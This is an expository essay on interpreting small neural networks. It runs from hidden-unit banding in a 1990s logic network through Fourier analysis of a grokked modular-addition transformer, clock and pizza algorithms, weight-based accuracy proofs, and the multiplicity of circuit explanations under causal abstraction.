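If the rules are exact, we don't need the weights once we know the rules. Smolensky himself wrote that to predict behaviour we can ignore everything below the highest level that we can describe exactly. If the rules are only approximations, the exact account is in terms of units and weights, though it may be hard to use. He compared using it to predicting the paths of 20 particles in a gas of 10,000, given 500,000 different forces, a problem that physicists avoid or leave to a computer. He also admitted that it would be "a genuine defeat" for his programme if symbolic programs gave exact and complete accounts.

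### A network for judging arguments

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, trained a network to name the form of an argument and judge whether it is valid. They took the 576 arguments from a textbook by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, whose second edition, *Connectionism and the Mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002), covers logic networks under the heading "Logical Inference as Pattern Recognition". The arguments use four letters, A to D, any of which may have a "not" in front of it. These are the valid forms:

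| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B. A. Therefore B. |
| Modus tollens | If A then C. Not C. Therefore not A. |
| Alternative syllogism, type 1 | D or A. Not D. Therefore A. |
| Alternative syllogism, type 2 | B or C. Not C. Therefore B. |
| Disjunctive syllogism, type 1 | Not both C and D. C. Therefore not D. |
| Disjunctive syllogism, type 2 | Not both A and D. D. Therefore not A. |

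The network has 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, it has 170 weights. Two of the inputs encode the connective (or, if...then, not both...and). The other 12 are just enough to encode the letter and the presence or absence of "not" at each of the four positions in an argument.

The hidden and output units are value units, which Dawson and Don Schopflocher introduced in 1992. A standard unit becomes more active as its weighted sum rises, whereas a value unit is most active when the sum s equals a particular value m, and less active on either side. Its activation is exp(−π(s − m)²), which is 1 when s equals m, 0.46 when they differ by 0.5, and 0.04 when they differ by 1.

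### From bands to a rule

Many people doubted that anyone could work out what such a network was doing. Smolensky and Michael Mozer had joked in 1989 that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued in 1991 that networks nobody can interpret should not count as theories of human thinking. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, a paper from 1997 that he published in 2000, describes how his group analysed theirs:

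1. Run all the training problems through the trained network and record each hidden unit's activation for each problem.
2. For each hidden unit, plot the activations as dots along a line, shifting each dot up or down at random so that they don't overlap.
3. Mark off the bands in which the dots bunch together.
4. Look for what the problems in each band have in common. This can be an input that always has the same value, or two inputs that always agree or always differ. Such a shared property is called a definite feature.

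Cluster analysis had grouped NETtalk's patterns across all hidden units at once, whereas this method analyzes one unit at a time. Hidden unit 8 gave the clearest result.

| Band | Problems | Mean activation | Connective inputs | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | if...then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | not both...and |

A unit that behaves like this is easy to construct. Suppose its weights from the two connective inputs are 1.9 and 0.6, its other weights are close to zero, and its preferred sum is 1.65. The sum is 0.6 for "or", 2.5 for "if...then" and 1.9 for "not both", which gives activations of about 0.03, 0.10 and 0.82. Anyone who knew the code for the connectives could work out what this unit does from its weights, without recording any activations.

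Berkeley warns that unit 8 is not typical. In unit 3, 456 problems fall into a band near zero and have no definite feature in common. Berkeley and his colleagues took bands near zero to contain the problems to which a unit is not sensitive. Another 86 problems fall into a band near 0.99, and in all of them the first letter of the first premise is also the letter of the conclusion, and the second letter of the first premise is also the letter of the second premise. Twelve more fall into a band around 0.81 and share a longer list of features. The three bands contain 554 problems, which leaves 22 unaccounted for.

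The rules come from combining the bands of all ten hidden units. Every valid modus ponens problem falls into band B of units 2, 7 and 8 and band A of the other seven. Together, the definite features of these ten bands amount to four conditions:

- The first premise has the form "if...then".
- Its first letter is the letter of the second premise.
- Those two letters both have a "not", or neither does.
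- Its second letter is the letter of the conclusion.

For example, "If not A then B. Not A. Therefore B" meets all four conditions. Unit 8 supplies the condition about the connective. Unit 3 supplies none, because its band A has no definite features. The other three conditions come from the remaining units.

The textbook rule also requires that the second letter of the first premise and the letter of the conclusion either both have a "not" or both lack one. Without this condition, "If A then B. A. Therefore not B" would count as valid. Berkeley explains that the network did not need it because the training set was restricted. Presumably no training problem met the other four conditions but failed this one.

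### Was the rule in the network?

All the problems in a band share its definite features, but problems outside the band may share them too. The twelve problems in unit 3's middle band also have both features of the band near 0.99. So do valid modus tollens problems and the second type of each syllogism. If the two letters in the first premise must differ, four letters and their negations give 48 versions of each form. If the set includes them all, 144 valid problems have both features, but the two upper bands together hold only 98 problems. The features therefore do not explain why a problem falls into one band rather than another. Unit 8 does not have this weakness, because its bands match the connectives one to one.

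The method can also detect only rules based on inputs that are constant, equal or opposite. The designers had already given the connective, the letters and the negations their own inputs, so the conditions of the textbook rule are of this kind. The method could not have found a rule about the number of 1s in a code, like the one that fits the sixteen-sentence network. Verschure's *Connectionist explanation* raises a similar problem about artificial systems in general, whose categories often come from the designer's experience rather than the system's own. It examines NETtalk and a sonar network and concludes that such models still depend completely on a symbolic description.

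The analysts did not invent the rule, though. They chose the terms for describing the inputs, but not which inputs unit 8 would ignore. Training could have produced ten units that each mixed connectives with letters. Goldsmith (1998) gives a more general defence, arguing that connectionist modelling involves a division of labour between the model and the modeller. On his view, the terms of a connectionist theory refer to abstract properties of what networks do, so we should not expect to find those properties in single units or connections.

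A more serious doubt, as with NETtalk's clusters, is whether the output units respond to the bands as the analysts' interpretation implies. When the connective changes from "or" to "if...then", unit 8's average activation rises by only 0.08. A change from "if...then" to "not both" raises it by 0.71, so the effect on an output unit's sum is about nine times as large. Unit 8 may therefore affect the output units mainly as a detector of "not both". Checking this would require the weights that lead out of unit 8, which Berkeley does not give.

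Unlike the banding method, which makes no direct use of weights, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) explains several small trained networks by analysing their weight matrices without looking at activations. In these networks, the inputs to a feature share a distinctive code spread across several neurons. Different codes use some of the same neurons, so a single neuron can seem to do several unrelated things.

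### Mushrooms and families

The bands depend partly on the kind of unit. *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* (Dawson and Medler, 1996) reports that the Alberta group did not find them typical of networks with standard units. Such networks may still follow rules, but this method is less likely to reveal them.

Dawson and Medler used the method on a network with four hidden value units that had learned to tell which of 8,124 described mushrooms were edible. Of the 4,208 edible ones, 4,064 fall into the lowest band of every hidden unit. In effect, the network classifies them as edible because it detects no sign of poison. The other edible mushrooms fall into three combinations of bands, with 48 in each. The definite features of a single band can fill a paragraph, with clauses such as "if it has bruises, it smells of almond or anise", yet an algorithm with five questions classifies all the mushrooms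 correctly. The method therefore does not simply return whatever simple rule the analysts already know, which makes the match with modus ponens more impressive.

In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) studied a network that learned to answer 312 questions about six family trees, such as who someone's father is. Two of its six hidden units identify the family, and the other four locate the person within it. When the question is about a certain woman's father, one unit has a band that covers her parents and another has a band that covers male relatives in general. Her father is the only person covered by the bands of all four units, although no single band identifies him. If the question is about her mother instead, only one of the four bands changes. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding because several broad detectors together identify something precise.

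Piercey and Dawson used this network to criticize Berkeley for concluding that subsymbols may not differ much from symbols. He relied on a definition by Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, on which any pattern that stands for something is a symbol. An activation in unit 8 stands for a connective, so it counts as a symbol. Piercey and Dawson object that this ignores how the network combines its bands. In the family network, one band of unit 4 stands for family 5, but without unit 0 the network would not give the right family name. They add that most bands in such networks do not have a meaning that a single symbol could express, even if some in the logic network do. They quote Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark that "has a handle" is not part of the concept "cup" in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

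Berkeley and Dawson agreed, however, that a network can look very classical inside and still provide a theory that no one can dismiss as a mere implementation (Dawson, Medler and Berkeley, 1997, *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations of classical theories*).

### Exact, approximate or imposed

The textbook rules predict the network's answers to the training problems because the network had learned its task. They would do so whatever the hidden units were doing. To explain the network exactly, the rules would also have to capture the steps inside it. One test would replace each hidden activation with the average for its band. If the rules are exact, every answer should stay the same, and moving a unit into a different band should change the answer as the rules predict. If the rules are only approximate, differences within the bands should sometimes affect the answer.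 If differences between bands don't affect the answer, or if some other division of the activations would work just as well, the rules are merely imposed on the network. Computer scientists have since developed formal tests of whether an algorithm matches a network in this way.

Berkeley reports no such test, so we cannot tell whether the rules are exact. But they are probably not just imposed on the network, at least for modus ponens. All the valid problems of that form fall into the same ten bands even though their letters and negations differ, and unit 8 separates the connectives perfectly.

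The network's rule is at best an approximation of textbook logic. Textbook modus ponens applies to any two sentences, however long, while the network has room for only four letters in fixed positions. The two rules also give different results for "If A then B. A. Therefore not B", so testing the network on this argument would be an easy way to find out which rule it follows.

The result counts slightly against Smolensky's view. He expected symbolic rules to match a system closely when it consciously follows rules stored in words, one at a time, but only roughly when it uses a practised skill and goes straight from input to output. The logic network works in this direct way, yet the rule that Berkeley's group found in it lacks only one of the textbook's five conditions. But this is a weak test of his view of intuition in general, because the problems were few and already followed strict rules.

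The logic network gives Fodor and Pylyshyn even less support. In the systems they had in mind, symbols have parts, and the operations depend on how those parts fit together. The logic network receives the parts of an argument in fixed places and sorts the whole into a category. The analysis found no step at which the network puts an expression together or takes one apart, so a rule can describe what the network does without the network implementing a symbolic system.

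## A transformer that learned modular addition

Berkeley's group did not report testing whether their rule could replace the logic network's hidden activity. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, ran tests of this kind on a transformer that had learned modular addition. They described most of the network with a short formula, then replaced parts of the network with the formula's values. Other researchers have since disagreed about which algorithm such networks use, and have tried to prove from the weights alone how accurate small networks are.

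### From two numbers to 113 scores

The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

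The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 226,000 parameters. Its input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign. It works in four stages:

1. A table called the embedding turns each number into a list of 128 values.
2. An attention layer mixes the lists for a and b. The proportions of the mix also depend on a and b, so this layer can in effect multiply a quantity calculated from a by one calculated from b.
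3. Each of 512 hidden units takes a weighted sum of the result and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise.
4. The final weights turn the hidden activations into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest score wins.

### Adding angles

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found resembles adding hours on a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the hand starts again after a full turn. On a dial with p numbers, each number a has the angle 2πa/p. The numbers can also go around the dial k times instead of once, which gives a the angle 2πka/p. Here k is called the frequency. With w = 2πk/p, the algorithm for one frequency is as follows:

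1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and hidden units combine them into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The final weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

The last step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can be part of the weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is 0 or a multiple of p, so the correct remainder c gets the highest score. The network doesn't need to divide, because the cosine repeats after every full turn.

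Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for 5. Combining them gives 0.623 and 0.782, which are the cosine and sine for 1, the remainder of 8 after division by 7. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on the dial, the correct answer still scores 1, but its two neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could change the result. Choosing another frequency only changes which wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, for example, eight steps make 112/113 of a full turn, so the answers 8 away from the correct one score 0.998.

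The network avoids this by adding up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer 8 away from the correct one scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablation

Much of this pattern is visible in the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and measures the strength of each, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. They also multiplied together the weight tables that connect the hidden units to the scores. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the resulting table with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. The proportions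 in the attention layer depend on lookup tables that can also be calculated from the weights, and a single wave accounts for 92% to 99% of the variation in each table.

The evidence for the middle of the algorithm came from activations. Nanda and colleagues ran the pairs through the network and found that, for 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. The final weights in effect take ten weighted sums of the hidden activations, two for each frequency w. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in these sums. The complete formula, with a fitted strength for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the scores.

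They then used ablation to check that the network depends on these quantities. The table gives the network's loss, a measure of error that would be about 4.7 if the network gave each of the 113 answers equal probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of the 433 hidden units with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of hidden activity | 0.00000012 |
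| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |

This is much stronger evidence than the bands in the logic network, because the formula fits the activity and can also replace it. The formula is still not exact in Smolensky's sense. Keeping only the five frequencies lowers the loss, so the unmodified network must also do something that the formula omits and that slightly hurts performance.

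The ablations were needed because a network can have a pattern in its weights without behaving accordingly. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the waves formed between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers was still masking the general algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which networks trained on data with many wrong labels were only 0.40% accurate. Idealised networks built from the positions of the waves in the original networks' weights were 95.8% accurate, so anyone who judged the original networks by those waves would have expected them to add well.

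### Seeing the waves

The analysts may have noticed some of the pattern by eye, without needing to know the mathematics already. Plots of the attention layer and of single hidden units show regular stripes, and Nanda and colleagues credit Tom Lieberum with finding this periodicity early in the project. But the stripes are easy to see only because the plots list the inputs in numerical order, which happens to suit addition.

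Fourier analysis can miss a simple pattern when the inputs are in the wrong order. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied the same analysis to a transformer that had learned to multiply two numbers and keep the remainder. The network seemed to use every frequency about equally, and the paper did not attempt a full interpretation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reordered the inputs and found a simple pattern in such a network, trained with p = 113.

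A smaller example, with p = 7, shows how this works. The powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each number from 1 to 6 has an exponent. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, and the fifth power of 3 leaves 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves 5 after division by 7. Multiplication has become addition on a dial with six positions. Suppose a unit's weights form one wave around this dial:

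| Order of the inputs | Weights |
|---|---|
| Numerical: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| By exponent: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 |

The same six weights look jumbled in one row and smooth in the other. With the inputs in the smooth row's order, the multiplication network uses only a few frequencies, and its hidden units fall into clear groups.

The weights therefore contained the pattern, but an investigator had to know or guess which arrangement would reveal it. The method Berkeley's group used had a similar limit, since it could find only rules of certain kinds. Unlike that method, this one can use ablation to show whether a pattern matters to the network, whatever led the investigator to look for it. *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that ordinary Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and other tasks may need mathematics that nobody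 has thought to try.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starts. All four used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces such differences in two-layer networks to competition between frequencies within each hidden unit during training. The frequencies' initial strength and alignment determine which one wins. The starting weights and the training thus explain why a network uses frequency 14 rather than 15.

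Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a larger difference in *The Clock and the Pizza* when they changed the architecture slightly. They used 59 numbers instead of 113 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention layer always mixes the inputs in equal proportions. Both answered every pair correctly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer adds angles, which they called the clock algorithm, and that the other uses what they called the pizza algorithm.

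The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. On a clock face, where 1 follows 12, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. Their halfway points all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can work out the sum from the line. But 5 and 11 also add up to 4, and because they are opposite each other, their halfway point is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The algorithm's scores are therefore the clock algorithm's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, which is close to 0 for nearly opposite numbers.

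Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor in the scores for correct answers. In the network with equal proportions, the scores depended strongly on a − b, while in the ordinary transformer they mostly did not. When they kept only one frequency in the first network's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75%. As they gradually restored ordinary attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Only 34% of their one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

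Later work suggests that the clock and pizza algorithms are closer than this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a pizza network whose scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (98% of the variation, compared with 86%). Its hidden units also responded weakly to twice their main frequency, which made up for the pizza algorithm's weakness with nearly opposite numbers. The pattern of a network's scores can therefore be misleading about the steps that produced them.

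McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, we can identify a whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. In the networks, the hidden units for one frequency narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on that frequency's dial. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well.

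McCracken and colleagues also show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. Their theorem implies that four random frequencies for p = 113 give at least an even chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analyzed all the hidden units for one frequency together, using each unit's weighted sum before it set negative values to 0. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these sums lay in two dimensions and formed the disc of halfway points that the pizza algorithm predicts. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock is possible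 in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is good evidence that the hidden layers of the two networks receive the same kind of information. But the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores remain, and the mathematical argument requires conditions on the embedding that the networks without circles may not meet.

Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how much detail we include. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compared networks built to follow six known procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. On their similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks that sorted the list in different ways averaged 0.43, while pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. Clock and pizza may be related in the way two sorting methods are.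 These comparisons are between different networks, so they don't show whether a single network has only one correct algorithm.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

The strictest test of an explanation based on weights is to use the weights to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 transformers they trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These transformers have an attention layer but, unlike the addition network, no layer of hidden units. Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that the network's true accuracy is at least the calculated value.

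The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It requires no understanding of how the network works, but it is very long. Gross and colleagues shortened it by using what they had learned about the mechanism. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network copies the numbers it attends to. In a sequence containing 50 and 47, 50 therefore gets about 40 times the weight of 47.

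Attention takes a weighted average, so a network that gets certain simpler sequences right must also get their mixtures right, and a proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations each proof takes and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks.

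| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two proofs take about the same amount of computation, but one's guarantee is twice as high as the other's. The stronger proof uses a better method for adding worst cases, which relies on the finding that some quantities in the network hardly change with certain inputs. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of one type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplified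 description more closely.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from small irregularities in the weights. A short proof replaces a large table of weights with a simple pattern and has to allow for the worst effect of whatever the pattern leaves out. When the network multiplies several such tables together, the worst cases multiply too. In one attempt, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such irregularities cancel out in practice.

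The weights are enough to establish how accurate the network is, since every proof uses them and none relies on a sample of test results. But only the longest proof needs no other description of the network. It repeats, for every input, the complete trace that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a straightforward explanation. For each shorter proof, someone first had to work out what groups of weights do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by how tight the guarantee is and its simplicity by how short the proof is, and notes a trade-off between the two.

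Yip and colleagues applied the approach to modular addition. They pointed out that earlier researchers had described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer computes one from the other. For addition modulo 59, they found that each hidden unit in a pizza network has a main frequency and a phase, which sets where its wave starts. The phase in the unit's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase in its input weights.

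This doubling explains how the layer works. If there were infinitely many units with evenly spread phases φ, their combined output would be the integral of ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) over a full turn of φ. Here w is again the frequency's angle per step, and ReLU sets negative values to 0. The integral equals ⅔cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's score multiplied by a constant. The real network has only 512 units, so it approximates the integral with a sum, as adding up rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

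From this description, Yip and colleagues could put an upper limit on the layer's error without running every input through it. For the four main frequencies of one network, they guaranteed limits of 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. The actual errors, which they found by checking every input, were 3% to 5%. The guarantee is loose, and it covers only the approximation in the hidden layer, not the accuracy of the network's answers. But it shows that a pattern in the weights can explain a step that Nanda and colleagues could describe only from activations.

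Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier groups had given different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation, which draws on both, let them prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. The proof ran three times faster than checking every input, a much smaller speedup than Gross and colleagues achieved.

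Checking every input is impossible when inputs can vary continuously, as the brightness of a pixel can. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automated proof tools to find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the whole network throughout a continuous range of inputs. The tools can also guarantee that this agreement holds when activations outside the circuit change within a given range. These proofs show which parts of a network are enough to produce a result, but someone still has to work out what those parts do.

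## Boolean networks that fit several explanations at once

Zhong and colleagues found the clock and pizza algorithms in different networks, so both accounts could be correct. A single network might also have several correct explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation and test each one. When one explanation passed, others nearly always did too.

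### Counting the explanations of one network

Their main example computes XOR, like the nine-number network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. One of their two searches starts from circuits:

1. List every part of the network that contains a path from the inputs to the output.
2. Delete everything else, run what remains on its own, and keep the circuits that make no errors.
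3. Go through each of these circuits layer by layer, and list the logic gates whose values match each unit's activations.

This search found 85 error-free circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Méloux and colleagues ignored trivial variations, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1, and considered only gates that correspond to single units, so a wider search would have found more. But they did not require circuits to be as small as possible, so some of the 85 may differ only in connections that do very little.

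A small invented network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. One hidden unit computes h1 = x1 + x2. The other computes h2 = 3(x1 + x2) − 2, with negative results set to 0. The network outputs 1 if 2h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs that are on | h1 | h2 | 2h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

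We could label h1 "at least one", because it is above 0.5 whenever any input is on, and h2 "both", because it is above 2 only when both inputs are on. The output is then "h1 and not h2". But h1 is also above 1.5 only when both inputs are on, and h2 is above 0.5 whenever any input is on. We could therefore swap the labels and describe the output as "h2 and not h1", which also fits all four inputs.

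### Changing a variable in the algorithm and the network

A stricter test is to change something inside the network and see whether the explanation predicts the result. The usual formal version is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe its basic form roughly as follows:

1. Assign each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, with no unit in two groups.
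2. Specify which activations of the group count as which value of the variable.
3. Require that setting the group's activations always has the same effect as setting the variable to the corresponding value.

In symbols, the requirement is τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values. Researchers often change the network by replacing activations with those from a run on a different input, which they call an interchange intervention.

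This test distinguishes between the two sets of labels. Suppose the invented network receives (0, 0), so both hidden units are 0, and we then set h2 to 1, its value when one input is on. The network computes 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, so the output stays 0. Under the original labels, "both" is still false because 1 is not above 2, and "at least one" is also false, so the predicted output is 0, which is correct. Under the swapped labels, "at least one" is now true and "both" is false, so the predicted output is 1, which is wrong. Each hidden unit has three possible values, which gives nine combinations. The original labels predict the output correctly for all nine, but the swapped labels do so only for the three that occur without interference.

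However, a different algorithm also passes. It counts the active inputs and outputs 1 if the count is one. The count is its only intermediate variable and corresponds to both hidden units together, with activations of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) representing counts of 0, 1 and 2. Copying both activations from another run copies the count, and the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions in their other search, which starts from an algorithm and looks for places in the network where it fits. They calculated that 56 formulas made of "and", "or" and "not" compute XOR within the depth they allowed. They tried only two algorithms on the example network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the units.

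The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. In networks with two units in each hidden layer, trained on various logic gates, the median number of explanations was 38 for the search that starts from circuits and 8 for the search that starts from algorithms. With five units per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone. The problem may therefore persist in large models, even though they do many things with the same units.

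They count two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This seems too strict. In the invented network, "at least one" and "both" together determine the count, and the count determines each of them, so the two algorithms that pass do not contradict each other. Similarly, if a second hidden layer merely copied the first, the same algorithm would fit in either layer without conflict. The totals may therefore include many explanations that are all true.

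### Circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They used a standard task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom were at the shop, Tom gave the drink to" and should continue with "Ann". After finding one circuit for the task, they searched for a second, penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each on its own ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and could still find other good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

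One check makes it less likely that the two circuits are complete, separate mechanisms. With the smaller circuit removed, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still had 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial to the larger one, or connections outside the larger circuit interfere with it. If they interfere, the larger circuit's success on its own is weak evidence about how the full model works.

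Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, left the rest of the model running. The experiments used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 hidden units and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 cases across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the preference on its own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link is tentative.

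Different circuits may still carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues that found such circuits, but reports that the circuits in its own experiments were not interchangeable.

### When the mapping may be anything

So far, each variable of an algorithm has corresponded to a group of whole units. Trained networks often spread a variable over units that also carry other information, so researchers usually recombine the activations before mapping variables onto them. For example, they may rotate the axes of activation space so that a variable can correspond to a direction instead of a unit. Geiger and colleagues used this method on a network that determines whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. They could not map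 this algorithm onto whole units, but they could after rotating the axes.

The general definition does not require the recombination to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
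- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result holds because of the assumptions about activations. If every input produces a different activation pattern, a complicated enough mapping can work as a lookup table from the pattern to the input, and from the input to whatever value the algorithm assigns. When an intervention changes that value, the mapping can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, so the mapping itself carries out the algorithm.

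Sutter and colleagues confirmed experimentally that such mappings can be learned. On the task with two pairs, a mapping matched the algorithm in over 80% of interventions on a network with random weights. On the task with two names, mappings reached 100% for untrained language models from the Pythia family. These models could not do the task, so we cannot infer from the match how they would do it.

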